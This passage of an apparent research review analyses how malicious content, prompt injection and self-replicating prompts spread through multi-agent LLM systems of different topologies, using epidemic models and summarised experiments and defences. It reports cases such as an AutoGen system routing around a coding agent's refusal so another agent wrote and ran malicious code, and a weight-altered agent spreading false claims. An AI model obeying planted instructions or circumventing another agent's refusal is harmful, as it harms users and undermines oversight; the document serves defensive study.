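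The choice of model mattered more than the arrangement of agents. GPT-5.4 completed at most 1.2% of harmful code tasks in any arrangement, and it resisted harmful browser tasks just as consistently. It completed more of the desktop tasks, between 6.8% and 15.9%, but it completed 11.4% of them when working alone. The ranking of topologies also changed with the model. In browser tasks, the star was clearly the worst for Qwen3-VL (37%, against 21% in the chain and 20% in the mesh), but for Llama 70B the mesh was about as bad as the star (35% and 36%).

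### When a hub helps

An orchestrator can protect a system only while it is uncompromised, since an attacker who controls it can reach every worker directly. Keeping it away from web pages and email removes one route of attack, but the orchestrators in the data-leak tests never queried the database themselves and still acted on text planted there. Naik and colleagues recommend checking every message between agents and alerting a person to anything suspicious, but they didn't test either measure. A check on the worker's paraphrase alone would lack the same information the orchestrator lacked.

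The orchestrator also needs answers it can compare, so several workers must get the same question and, ideally, different sources. Most orchestrators instead divide the work, so no worker's answer is checked by another. A designer could limit the extra work by duplicating only the steps that lead to an irreversible action, such as deleting files or sending data out of the company. Comparison helps against one bad worker among several, but not against a harmful request from the user, because honest workers will return matching answers to it.

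The outcome of those requests depends on whether an agent that knows the whole goal can refuse, and whether its refusal stops the system. In one of the AutoGen runs that Triedman and colleagues describe, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, but the system worked around the refusal as it would any other obstacle. The agent responsible for reading files wrote malicious code itself, with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent ran it.

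Hagag and colleagues included no safety instructions in their prompts and didn't test a separate monitor. Some of the star's poor results in browser tasks may therefore come from orchestrators that had the information to refuse but weren't told to.

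## Fully connected networks: faster spread and more dissenting voices

An orchestrator can reject a worker's bad answer only if it has another answer to compare it with. In a fully connected group, every agent can make that comparison because it reads all the others, but the attacker's message also reaches everyone in one step. Yu and colleagues' fully connected group showed both effects, losing accuracy quickly at first but ending with much higher accuracy than the star network.

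The extra channels in a fully connected network tend to help it resist malicious information when each agent is hard to persuade and the honest agents can contradict the attacker, but they tend to make it more vulnerable when agents give in easily or the attack doesn't depend on persuasion.

### A vote among five agents

Suppose five agents read each other's messages and then vote on a yes-or-no question. One is malicious and always votes for the wrong answer. Each of the other four switches to the wrong answer with probability q, independently of the rest. Because the attacker already supplies one wrong vote, the majority is wrong if at least two of the four switch. The probability that none of them switches is (1 − q)⁴, and the probability that exactly one does is 4q(1 − q)³, so

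P(wrong majority) = 1 − (1 − q)⁴ − 4q(1 − q)³

The alternative is to rely on one agent that has read the attacker's message, which is wrong with probability q.

| q | One exposed agent is wrong | Majority of five is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 1.4% |
| 0.10 | 10% | 5.2% |
| 0.20 | 20% | 18.1% |
| 0.30 | 30% | 34.8% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 68.8% |

The vote and a single agent do equally well at q = (5 − √13)/6, or about 0.23. Below that value, the honest agents usually outvote the attacker, and above it, the vote does worse than a single agent.

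The break-even point depends on group size. With three agents, the attacker needs only one convert, which it gets with probability 1 − (1 − q)². That is always more than q, so voting never helps. With seven agents, the attacker needs three converts out of six, and voting helps only when q is below about 0.35.

The calculation is probably biased against the group because it uses the same q for both options, and an agent that also reads honest agents should be harder to persuade than one that reads only the attacker. In the worked example based on the Friedkin-Johnsen model, reading four honest agents as well as the attacker roughly halved an agent's final belief in the wrong answer.

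### Why agents switch together

The assumption that agents switch independently is much harder to defend. Most groups in these experiments run a single model, so an argument that persuades one copy will probably persuade the others. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) reviewed 15 published designs for AI trading systems and found that 12 ran on the GPT-4 family.

Mixing models from different companies helps less than it might seem. Wang and Saxena cite a comparison of more than 350 models in which, on one leaderboard, two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even across companies. In Wang and Saxena's own tests, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash each sold an entire stock position after reading one fake headline, so a committee of the three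 would have voted unanimously to sell.

If the four honest agents either all switch or all keep their answer, the majority is wrong with probability q, and five agents are no safer than one. The risk is higher still if one switch causes another. An agent that has switched argues for the wrong answer in the next round, so the remaining honest agents hear two agents arguing for it. As an illustration, suppose each honest agent independently switches with probability q = 0.1 in the first round and agents never switch back. If exactly one has switched, each of the other three independently switches with probability 0.3 in the second round. The majority is then wrong at least 24% of the time after two rounds (0.052 + 0.292 × (1 − 0.7³)), compared with 5.2% after one.

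### Errors and correct answers use the same channels

A channel between agents can spread right answers as well as wrong ones. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how each spreads on the same graphs. Six GPT-3.5 agents with different roles answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The researchers collected 500 questions that the group got right and 500 that it got wrong.

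To plant an error, the researchers changed one agent's prompt so that it gave a wrong answer to a question the group had got right. To plant a correct answer, they put it into one agent's prompt for a question the group had got wrong. They then recorded whether the group's final answer changed. They tested a fully connected graph, a chain, and graphs in between, made by adding or removing channels at random. All the channels ran one way, so in the fully connected graph each agent read the answers of all the agents before it.

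Shen and colleagues found that planted errors had the most influence in the fully connected graph and up to 19% less in the chain. Planted correct answers had the least influence in the chain and 10.5% more in the fully connected graph. In a sparse graph, few agents read the planted answer directly, and each agent that relays it may replace it with its own view. In a dense graph, most agents receive the answer directly in their prompts, whether it is right or wrong.

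Those percentages probably understate the effect of density, because the researchers' score divides each agent's influence by the square root of its degree, which gives highly connected agents less weight. In a fully connected graph of six agents, every agent has five channels and a weight of 0.45, while the average weight in a chain is 0.80. If the percentages are relative changes and all six agents are equally influential, a planted error changed the final answer about 2.2 times as often in the fully connected graph as in the chain, and a planted correct answer did so about twice as often. More connections would then help only if an agent often knows something that the rest of the group doesn't, and an attacker makes density less likely to help.

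Ordinary accuracy was highest at moderate density. Shen and colleagues also compared random graphs of moderate density with graphs from AgentPrune and AgentDropout, two methods that learn which channels or agents to remove. The learned graphs were no better than the random ones at limiting errors while letting correct answers through. They argue that a good graph has many channels around agents that are likely to be right and few around agents that are likely to be wrong. A method that mainly learns to remove channels has little information about which agent is right on a particular question, which may explain why the learned graphs did no better than random ones.

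The tie applies only to how answers spread. On six standard tests with GPT-4o, the learned graphs were about three points more accurate than the random ones:

| Arrangement | Average accuracy on six tests |
|---|---|
| One agent | 80.80% |
| Fully connected | 82.16% |
| Tree | 83.43% |
| Chain | 84.53% |
| Random | 85.33% |
| AgentPrune | 88.09% |
| AgentDropout | 88.48% |

With no attack, the fully connected group was the least accurate of the multi-agent arrangements. On two of the maths tests, it scored lower than a single agent (80.10% against 82.30%, and 84.01% against 86.55%).

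Shen and colleagues then built a method that chooses a graph for each question by combining a model of how errors spread in a chain with a model of how correct answers spread in a fully connected group. Its average accuracy was 91.38%. When they planted an adversarial prompt in one agent, accuracy fell by up to 11.8% in simple layouts such as the chain and tree, but by only 1.24% with their method. In the earlier test, the chain had been the layout most resistant to planted errors. The two tests used different models and different kinds of interference, so it remains unclear how robust a chain is.

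### Agents that answer before they read

Chataigner and colleagues compared dense and sparse layouts more directly, with five agents in each of five topologies. The agents predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, would reoffend within two years, or would return to hospital within 30 days. Each task covered 1,000 people, half of them women. The researchers planted gender-based verdicts and recorded how many later decisions changed.

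In the fully connected group, every agent answered alone, read the others' answers, revised its own twice, and then voted. The mesh worked the same way with fewer channels between agents. The researchers replaced between one and four of the five answers in these two layouts, and one at a time in the chain and ring. The affected agents then went back to answering normally, so the attack consisted of planted messages rather than agents committed to defending them.

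Replacing one to three answers hardly changed later decisions in the fully connected group or the mesh. Replacing four changed 12% of Qwen3-8B's later decisions in the fully connected group and slightly fewer in the mesh. In the chain, replacing only A1's answer changed about 25% of the next agent's decisions, and replacing only A2's changed 32%. The effect on fairness was also smaller in the fully connected group. The difference between men and women in how often the system recognised a true positive case grew by at most 0.25 there, even with four of the five answers replaced, compared with as much as 0.70 in the chain and 0.61 in the ring.

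The vote explains part of the gap, as does the number of honest voices. The results for Qwen3-8B also suggest that it matters whether an agent had answered on its own before it read anyone else:

| Agent that reads the biased verdict | Biased messages it reads | Already gave its own answer | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf in the star, after the hub | 1 | No | about 27% |
| A2 in the chain, after A1 | 1 | No | about 25% |
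| A3 in the chain, after A2 | 1 | No | 32% |
| Hub in the star, after four leaves | 4 | Yes | about 13.5% |
| A1 in the ring, after A5 | 1 | Yes | about 14% |
| Remaining honest agent in the fully connected group | 4 | Yes | below 16.5% |

Agents that had already given an answer changed it roughly half as often, even when every message they read was biased. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, this would correspond to the pull of an agent's original belief. The one clear exception came when the researchers replaced A4's answer in the ring. A1 then changed 28% of its decisions despite having answered before, perhaps because the bias reached it in A5's words.

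Chataigner and colleagues recommend that agents decide independently before they exchange information. The fully connected group in their study does this by design, but a chain could do the same if each agent recorded its own answer before opening its predecessor's message. If the table is a good guide, sparse networks could then get some of the safety credited to dense ones, with one extra answer per agent.

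The star network offers the best evidence for the value of a dissenting voice. The hub almost never changed its decision when the researchers replaced the answers of one, two or three of the four leaves with biased ones, but it changed about 13.5% of its decisions when they replaced all four. A single honest leaf, together with the hub's own first answer, was enough to keep the hub's decision unchanged. This pattern was clear for Qwen3-8B and the two Gemma models. In the three set-ups whose decisions also varied a lot without any attack, the number of changes grew with each additional biased leaf.

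Some of these changes are disturbance rather than persuasion. In repeated tests on Qwen3-8B, planted verdicts unrelated to gender often changed decisions more than the biased verdicts did, but not systematically towards the gender bias. Gemma-4-26B-A4B moved away from the planted bias in the chain and ring. The effect also varied by task. Across positions in the chain, Qwen3-8B changed at most 15% of its income predictions, compared with up to 41% for reoffending and 44% for hospital readmission.

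### Longer discussions

When an agent's answer was replaced with a biased one, the effect on that agent shrank between the first and second rounds of revision in the fully connected group and the mesh. The agent could read other views, and no agent repeated the biased one on purpose. If an attacker stays in the conversation, the effect can grow with more rounds instead.

*Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of a shared chatroom in which every agent saw every message. The attacker altered one agent's weights so that it treated a false claim as true and supported it with plausible invented evidence. The other agents were ordinary copies of Vicuna, Llama 3 or Gemma. The false claims spread further as the conversation went on. Those designed to provoke conflict spread slightly less than neutral ones,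 but their influence also grew with each turn.

The altered agent scored about as well as before on MMLU, so a test of general ability would not have exposed it. Some agents stored the chat and searched it later, and they kept repeating the false claims after the conversation ended. Ju and colleagues studied only the chatroom, so their results don't show whether a sparser layout would have slowed the spread.

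### Forums that everyone reads

A forum, group chat or shared message board is a fully connected network even if no agent ever writes to another directly, because everyone who reads it receives every message. Wang and Saxena use a standard calculation from the study of epidemics to show why this is risky for self-replicating prompts. Let k be the number of agents that read each message, and p the probability that a reader both obeys the planted text and passes it on. One compromised agent then compromises

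R = k × p

others on average. An outbreak can keep going only if R is greater than 1. In a one-way chain k is 1, so R equals p and every outbreak eventually ends. In a forum of n agents k is n − 1, so R rises with every new member.

The same model gives the probability that an outbreak from one compromised agent takes off. Let d be the probability that it dies out. The outbreak dies out if, for each of the agent's k readers, either the reader is not compromised (probability 1 − p) or it is compromised but the spread it causes dies out (probability p·d). Therefore d is the smallest solution of d = (1 − p + p·d)ᵏ between 0 and 1, and the outbreak takes off with probability 1 − d.

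Wang and Saxena take p from published tests of prompt injection on recent models:

| Model | p | Readers needed for R above 1 | Chance of an outbreak with 10 readers | With 20 readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.7% | 10 | 14% | 85% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 27.2% | 4 | 95% | over 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6% | 4 | 97% | over 99% |
| GPT-5.4, attack adapted to get past defences | 63.3% | 2 | over 99% | over 99% |

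Claude Opus 4.6, the most resistant model in its test, resisted a planted message almost nine times in ten. StockAgent, one of the trading systems in the review, has a forum where each post reaches every other agent. If every agent ran Opus 4.6, the forum would still pass the threshold at 11 agents. With a model ten times as resistant (p = 1.07%), the threshold would rise only to 95 agents.

Limiting the number of readers, k, works as well as hardening the model to lower p, because R depends only on the product of k and p. If a forum of 100 agents were split into separate rooms of nine, k would be 8 and R would be 0.86 with Opus 4.6. This works only if the rooms are separate, because an agent that posts in two of them has twice as many readers.

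This calculation doesn't include honest messages. An honest agent that reads a false claim can post a correction, and its neighbours can weigh it against the claim. But an honest agent that ignores a planted instruction usually has no reason to post anything against it, so ten honest agents give the eleventh no protection. This may be why dense groups did so badly in Men and colleagues' experiments with self-copying attack text.

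Some of the model's limits make the risk look larger than it is. The values of p come from tests of whether an agent carries out a planted instruction. To spread the instruction, the agent must also pass the text on, and Papadopoulos and colleagues found that infected agents often don't do this. Wang and Saxena therefore treat these values as upper limits.

The calculation also assumes that every message reaches uninfected readers, which is true only early in an outbreak. In a closed forum of 11 agents, infected agents soon post mainly to others that are already infected. But agents may read the same post several times, and an attacker can post more than once, which gives each reader more chances to become infected. If all the agents run the same model, a text that works on one will probably work on most.

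Agents can also spread harm without being compromised. Every trader in a market reads the price, so it acts as a message to all of them. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, 400 agents read the same fake headline, and each sold its whole position at once. The market crashed in every run. None of the agents had obeyed a planted instruction, so a filter for compromised agents would have detected nothing. Halting trade automatically, without waiting for a model's decision, prevented the crash.

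### Removing channels during a run

A designer who doesn't know in advance which agent will become malicious can start with a dense network and remove an agent's channels when it begins to misbehave. This stops the attacker from reaching the honest agents while keeping them connected to each other.

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a graph neural network on conversations in which the attackers are known. The network learns from both the messages and who sent them to whom. After each round, it estimates the probability that each agent is compromised. The system then cuts all outgoing channels of the agents it flags, so they can still read other agents' messages but can't send any in the next round.

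Wang and colleagues count the share of agents that give wrong or malicious answers. For planted instructions on common-sense questions, with GPT-4o-mini in every role, the results were:

| Shape | Before discussion | After three rounds, no defence | After three rounds, with G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 29.06% | 45.93% | 27.50% |
| Tree | 29.06% | 45.31% | 31.87% |
| Star | 29.06% | 48.75% | 29.06% |
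| Random | 28.75% | 54.23% | 29.37% |

The defence kept the rate close to its starting point, which suggests that it stopped the spread without undoing the original compromise. Across five models, it lowered the rate by an average of 24.74 percentage points in the better-connected networks (star and random) and 18.01 points in the chain and tree. The largest effect was in the star with DeepSeek-V3, where the rate fell from 74.37% to 29.06%. The detector's training data included fully connected groups, but the main results don't include a separate score for them.

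A detector trained on groups of eight agents also worked on larger ones without retraining. In a network of 65 agents, the rate after three rounds fell from 50.77% to 11.54%, and in a network of 80 agents it fell from 22.81% to 2.19%.

G-Safeguard did not always help. When the attack used manipulated tools and the agents ran Claude 3.5 Haiku, the rate was higher with the defence than without it in all four shapes, rising from 16.67% to 25.00% in the star. In a test with agents in different roles, the detector recognised attackers with just over 80% accuracy, so mistakes are common enough to matter.

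The harm from mistakenly silencing an honest agent depends on the topology. Miao and colleagues described a case in which their detector silenced a harmless hub and cut off all communication in the star. In a fully connected group of six, silencing one honest agent leaves the others with four of their five sources. If an attacker is still active, its share of what they read rises from a fifth to a quarter. Removing channels therefore suits dense networks best, because their agents still have other sources. Miao and colleagues also found that cutting off two agents per round gave much of the protection with less disruption. Their detector came close to G-Safeguard's results without learning from examples of attacks.

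Removal also comes late. G-Safeguard checks messages at the end of each round, and by then every agent in a fully connected group has read the attacker's messages. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some agents will already be compromised when the detector identifies an attacker. One exposure may do little harm if the attacker has to persuade the others over several rounds, but it may be enough for a self-replicating prompt to spread.

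*TopoSHIELD* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cuts connections more selectively. It follows the conversation over time and scores the risk of each agent and each channel. It then removes the riskiest channels, so an agent can lose one and keep the rest, and isolates groups of compromised agents. With GPT-4o it reduced toxic output by 58% and kept the task success rate above 90%, so the defence lowered success by less than ten percentage points. The 58% can't be compared directly with G-Safeguard's results, which measure the share of wrong or malicious agents.

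## The epidemic threshold of a network, and why hubs lower it

Wang and Saxena's calculation for forums assumes that every message has the same number of readers. That suits a forum, where everyone reads everything, but in a large population a few agents may have hundreds of channels while most have a handful. Around 2001, physicists studying diseases and computer viruses found that such hubs can sustain an infection that would die out if every agent had the same number of channels.

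### Equal degrees

Agents can catch malicious content and later recover from it. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues, 2015), a review of the field, describes two basic models of recovery. In the susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model, an individual that recovers can catch the infection again. This fits an agent whose memory is cleared but which would still fall for the same text. In the susceptible-infected-recovered (SIR) model, recovery brings permanent immunity. This fits an agent whose operator has permanently blocked the text.

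Let β be the probability that an infected agent infects a given neighbour in one round, and δ the probability that it recovers in one round. It then stays infected for 1/δ rounds on average. Early in an outbreak almost all its neighbours are uninfected, so an agent with k channels infects about

k × β/δ

others before it recovers. This is R from the forum calculation with β/δ in place of p, so the outbreak grows if it is above 1. Writing τ for β/δ, the condition is τ > 1/k, and 1/k is the epidemic threshold.

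For example, suppose every agent has four channels, planted text stays in memory for ten rounds on average (δ = 0.1), and each contact succeeds 1% of the time (β = 0.01). Then τ is 0.1, below the threshold of 0.25, so each infected agent infects 0.4 others on average and the outbreak dies out. If the text stayed in memory for 50 rounds, τ would be 0.5 and the outbreak would grow, even though each contact would still succeed 1% of the time.

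With no recovery (δ = 0), there is no threshold. Any positive transmission probability is enough for the text to reach every agent connected to the seed, and the topology affects only how long this takes.

This calculation counts all k channels, including the one through which the agent was infected. Under the SIR model, the neighbour on that channel cannot be infected again, so only k − 1 channels can spread the infection and the threshold is somewhat higher. The difference matters in a ring, where k is 2, but hardly at all for an agent with 50 channels.

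### Why a random channel tends to lead to a hub

Suppose 90 agents have two channels each and ten hubs have 20 each. The hubs are 10% of the agents but have 200 of the 380 channel ends, so someone who picks a channel at random and follows it to one end reaches a hub more than half the time.

An infection travels along channels, so it reaches hubs early and often. In general, if P(k) is the share of agents with k channels and ⟨k⟩ is the mean degree, a random channel leads to an agent with k channels with probability k·P(k)/⟨k⟩. The average degree of an agent reached this way is therefore

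Σ k · k·P(k)/⟨k⟩ = ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩

where ⟨k²⟩ is the mean of the squared degrees. In the example, the mean degree is 3.8 and the mean square is 43.6, so an agent at the end of a random channel has 11.5 channels on average. This number replaces k in the earlier condition, and the threshold becomes

τ > ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩

For these 100 agents it is 0.087. If all of them had 3.8 channels it would be 0.263.

The mean square of the degrees equals their squared mean plus their variance, so the threshold can also be written as 1/(⟨k⟩ + variance/⟨k⟩). If every agent has the same degree k, the variance is zero and the threshold is again 1/k. Any variation in degree lowers the threshold, even if the total number of channels stays the same.

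Zhou, Fu and Wang, in *Epidemic dynamics on complex networks*, credit this result to Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani, who derived it in 2001 from an equation that also predicts how large an outbreak becomes. Let Θ be the probability that a random channel leads to an infected agent. An uninfected agent with k channels becomes infected at a rate proportional to kβΘ and an infected one recovers at rate δ. When the two balance, the infected share of agents with k channels is

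i(k) = τkΘ / (1 + τkΘ)

Θ is itself the average of i(k) over random channels. Substituting one equation into the other and dividing by Θ gives

(τ/⟨k⟩) × Σ k²·P(k) / (1 + τkΘ) = 1

The left side is largest when Θ is 0, where it equals τ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩. If this value is below 1, the equation has no solution and the infection can't persist. The result assumes that channels join agents at random, so hubs are connected to each other no more often than expected from their numbers of channels.

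### Power laws and a threshold of zero

In a scale-free network, the fraction P(k) of nodes with degree k is proportional to k raised to a negative power. If P(k) is proportional to k^−2.5, the mean square degree is proportional to the sum of k² × k^−2.5, or k^−0.5, over all degrees. These terms shrink so slowly that their sum grows without limit, roughly as 2√K, as the largest degree K increases. The mean degree is proportional to the sum of k^−1.5, which converges. The epidemic threshold is the mean degree divided by the mean square degree, so it falls towards zero as K increases.

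An exponent of exactly 3 is the boundary. The terms are then 1/k, whose sum grows without limit but only logarithmically. Above 3, the sum converges and the threshold stays above zero. The table gives the threshold when the smallest degree is 4:

| Largest degree | Exponent 2.5 | Exponent 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.053 | 0.115 |
| 1,000 | 0.017 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.096 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.094 |

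Zhou, Fu and Wang describe the problem this result solved. Computer viruses and measles can persist for a long time in a tiny fraction of a population, but the older theory, which assumed that all individuals have similar degrees, predicted that an infection strong enough to persist would reach many of them.

Blanchard, Chang and Krüger, in *Epidemic Thresholds on Scale-Free Graphs*, called the original argument "largely heuristic" but intuitively convincing, and checked it in 2003 with a model of their own. In their random graphs, each agent chooses a number of partners that follows a power law, and may prefer active partners. They approximated an outbreak as a branching process, in which each infection produces a random number of new ones, and found that the threshold disappears exactly when the mean square of the degrees diverges. They attributed this to a cluster that forms when there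 is no threshold. The cluster contains a fixed share of the population, and its longest path stays the same length however large the network grows, so an infection that enters it always has many other agents within a few steps.

Real populations are finite, so the threshold is never zero. Zhou, Fu and Wang credit Robert May and Alun Lloyd with first pointing this out.

### Ten thousand agents

A finite example gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose a population of 10,000 agents has degrees from 4 to 100 that follow a power law with an exponent of 2.5. The calculation needs three sums over k from 4 to 100:

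| Sum | Value |
|---|---|
| Σ k^−2.5 | 0.0999 |
| Σ k^−1.5 | 0.8669 |
| Σ k^−0.5 | 16.305 |

The mean degree is 0.8669/0.0999 = 8.68, and the mean squared degree is 16.305/0.0999 = 163.2. The threshold is therefore 8.68/163.2 = 0.053. If every agent had 8.68 channels, the threshold would be 0.115, more than twice as high. If every agent had only the minimum of four, it would be 0.25.

Nearly half of these agents have four or five channels, and only about 125 have 50 or more. Those 125 agents, 1.3% of the population, have 10% of the channel ends and contribute 37% of the mean square. A random sample of a few dozen agents could easily miss them, which would make the estimated threshold much too high.

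Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's equation also gives the share of agents infected at any one time once the outbreak has settled. The next table compares the heavy-tailed population with one in which every agent has 8.68 channels.

| τ | Infected, heavy-tailed degrees | Infected, equal degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.08 | 10.5% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 32% | 23% |
| 0.30 | 57% | 62% |

A projection that gives every agent the same degree can therefore predict too few infections or too many. At τ = 0.08 it predicts that the outbreak dies out, but about a tenth of the agents stay infected. At τ = 0.30 it predicts slightly too many infections, because half the agents in the heavy-tailed population have only four or five channels and are harder to reach. Anyone who uses the average number of contacts to decide whether a self-replicating prompt can spread is also assuming equal degrees, and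 this assumption does the most harm when transmission is weak.

At τ = 0.08, about 60% of the agents with 100 channels are infected at any one time, compared with 6% of those with four. Hubs recover as quickly as other agents, but they have so many neighbours that they soon catch the infection again.

### The rule for any fixed graph

The mean and the mean square describe a large random network. For six agents whose channels are known, a more exact rule uses the adjacency matrix. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, derive it for groups of language-model agents. While few agents are infected, the probability that agent i is infected in the next round is approximately

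sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)·sᵢ(t) + β × (sum of sⱼ(t) over the agents that i reads)

The first part is the chance that agent i was already infected and has not recovered. The second is the chance that it catches the infection from someone it reads. After several rounds, the probabilities of the different agents usually settle into fixed proportions and all change by the same factor in each round. That factor is 1 − δ + βλ, where λ is the spectral radius of the adjacency matrix. It is above 1, and the outbreak grows, if

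β/δ > 1/λ

Zhou, Fu and Wang give the same threshold, one over the largest eigenvalue, for networks where hubs link to other hubs more often or less often than chance would predict. In a network where every agent has k channels, the largest eigenvalue is k, so the threshold is again 1/k.

The star and the two-way chain also have simple formulas for λ. In a star, let h be the hub's score in the eigenvector and l each leaf's score. Each leaf is connected only to the hub, so λl = h. The hub is connected to n − 1 leaves, so λh = (n − 1)l. Together these give λ² = n − 1. For a two-way chain, λ is 2cos(π/(n + 1)), which is always below 2.

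| Shape | Spectral radius | 6 agents: radius | 6 agents: threshold | 101 agents: radius | 101 agents: threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, two-way | 2cos(π/(n + 1)) | 1.80 | 0.555 | 2.00 | 0.500 |
| Ring | 2 | 2 | 0.500 | 2 | 0.500 |
| Star | √(n − 1) | 2.24 | 0.447 | 10 | 0.100 |
| Fully connected | n − 1 | 5 | 0.200 | 100 | 0.010 |

With six agents, the chain, ring and star have similar thresholds. With 101 agents, the chain and the star both have 100 channels, but the star's threshold is a fifth of the chain's. The fully connected group has a threshold a tenth of the star's, but it needs 5,050 channels.

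The star also shows that the formula for random networks can give the wrong threshold for a particular graph. In a star of 101 agents, the mean degree is 1.98 and the mean square is 100, so the formula gives a threshold of 0.020, a fifth of the value in the table. The formula assumes that a hub can infect other well-connected agents, but a star has only one hub. An infected hub infects about 100τ leaves, and each of those leaves infects the hub with strength τ, so the outbreak grows if 100τ × τ is above 1, or τ is above 0.1.

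A one-way chain has a spectral radius of 0, as does any network without a loop, such as a pipeline in which each agent hands its work forward. Nothing an agent sends can come back to it, so an infection can't keep itself going, however easily it spreads. By this rule a pipeline is always below the threshold, which is hard to reconcile with the damage that a single upstream error does in chains.

### Fits to small groups of agents

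Xie and colleagues tested the equations behind the rule on five agents. In each trial they planted a random codeword at one agent, let the group exchange messages for five rounds, and counted an agent as infected if its output contained the exact codeword. They ran 20 trials per topology and fitted β and δ to the average share of infected agents. The table adds the spectral radius λ of each graph and the quantity βλ − δ, which should be positive if the codeword spreads.

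| Topology | β | δ | Spectral radius | βλ − δ | Infected at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star, two-way | 0.67 | 0.000 | 2 | 1.34 | 100% |
| Chain, one-way | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | −0.005 | 92% |
| Fully connected | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 1.46 | 98.2% |

The curves fit closely, but the chain contradicts the threshold rule. The chain's value is below zero, so the codeword should have faded, yet it reached almost every agent. The rule describes long-run behavior, and the experiment lasted only five rounds. With a recovery rate of 0.005, an infected agent stays infected for 200 rounds on average. A pipeline that finishes in a few steps can be thoroughly compromised long before recovery makes any difference.

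Another problem is that the fitted transmission rate β was 2.5 times as high in the chain as in the fully connected group. If β describes the agents and the matrix describes the network, the same kind of codeword should give a similar β in both. A likely reason for the difference is that an agent that reads four messages gives each one less attention than an agent that reads one, as in Abedini and colleagues' model of shared attention. If so, adding channels raises the spectral radius but lowers β, and the threshold rule with a fixed β overstates the danger of dense networks.

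The close fit is also weak evidence for the model, because Xie and colleagues adjusted two parameters to match four points on each curve, the average infection in each of rounds two to five. They also started the model with the same infection probability for every agent, so it ignores where in the network the infection began.

The fits to logs of realistic attacks on about four agents were less accurate than the fits for codewords among five agents. The mean squared error was 0.029, so the predicted share of infected agents was typically off by about 17 percentage points. LangGraph and CrewAI are both stars with an orchestrator at the hub, but the fitted β was 0.47 for LangGraph and 0.22 for CrewAI, and the attacks succeeded 99.7% and 42.2% of the time, respectively.

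A separate test compared planting an error at the hub of these two systems with planting it at a worker:

| System | Infected when the error starts at the hub | Infected when it starts at a worker |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |

The equations predict the direction of this difference but not its size. Early in an outbreak, a seed's influence is proportional to its score in the eigenvector, so the hub of a star is √(n − 1) times as influential as a leaf. For the four agents that Xie and colleagues used in these frameworks, the predicted ratio is about 1.7, but the measured ratios were 6.3 and 10.3. The model gives the hub the same β as every other agent, while a real orchestrator seems to reject or ignore much of what a single worker reports.

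The rule also failed to separate contained outbreaks from uncontained ones when the researchers added a defence. Their filter splits each message into single claims, checks them, and sends back any message with a claim it finds false, leaving the topology unchanged. In the LangGraph star, the strict version of the filter cut the final share of infected agents from 80% to 4%, and the fitted β fell from 0.42 to 0.04. But the fitted δ was zero, so βλ − δ was still positive, at 0.07, which under the rule means that errors spread. In a run this short, how fast errors spread matters more than whether they would keep spreading in the long run. Xie and colleagues describe their indicator as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

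These experiments estimated β and δ from the same outbreaks that the parameters were meant to explain. A proper test would first measure both parameters in pairs of agents, then place the same agents in networks above and below the predicted threshold.

### A measured matrix of influence

*Contagion Networks* comes closer to that design because it measures each agent's influence on every other agent separately. Three agents running the same DeepSeek model each had a mix of five answering strategies, such as reasoning step by step or citing evidence. One agent judged pairs of answers from another for 20 rounds, and the judged agent shifted its mix towards the strategies that won. The measure of influence is the relative size of that shift.

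| Judge | Effect on A | Effect on B | Effect on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (prefers structure) | – | 0.143 | 0.165 |
| B (neutral) | 0.208 | – | 0.211 |
| C (prefers evidence) | 0.178 | 0.304 | – |

The paper puts a 1 in each empty cell, which represents an agent's influence on itself, and reports a spectral radius of 1.39. Because this is above 1, the paper concludes that preferences would cascade through a fully connected group of these agents.

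The conclusion comes from the ones on the diagonal. Adding 1 to every diagonal cell adds 1 to the spectral radius, so any positive influence gives a value above 1. The ones mean that agents never recover, and without recovery every outbreak is above the threshold. Without the ones, the spectral radius is 0.39. The paper acknowledges that its criterion is nearly tautological and recommends the version without the ones, with a threshold of 1, for future work. It also claims that this change would preserve the classification into spreading and dying out. That is wrong, because 0.39 is well below 1 and each round of influence would be weaker than the last.

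The matrix might not measure influence. In a control experiment, coin flips replaced the judges. The update rule shifts an agent's strategies whichever answer wins, so random verdicts also produce a shift. In one comparison, the average was 0.202 with real judges and 0.134 with coin flips, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). In another, the average was larger with coin flips, at 0.169 against 0.149 (p = 0.589).

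The paper argues that the whole matrix still carries a signal, because the coin-flip matrix has a spectral radius of only about 1.19, including the ones on the diagonal. That figure is hard to reconcile with the averages. Two influences act on each agent, so an average influence of 0.169 should give a spectral radius of about 1.34 if the entries are of similar size. That is higher than the 1.296 measured for a group of three different models.

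The paper also directly tested a fully connected group in a single run. The diversity of the agents' strategies, measured as entropy, fell by 0.9% to 1.6% over 20 rounds. The drop is consistent with the predicted cascade, but a change this small in one run could easily be the same random drift.

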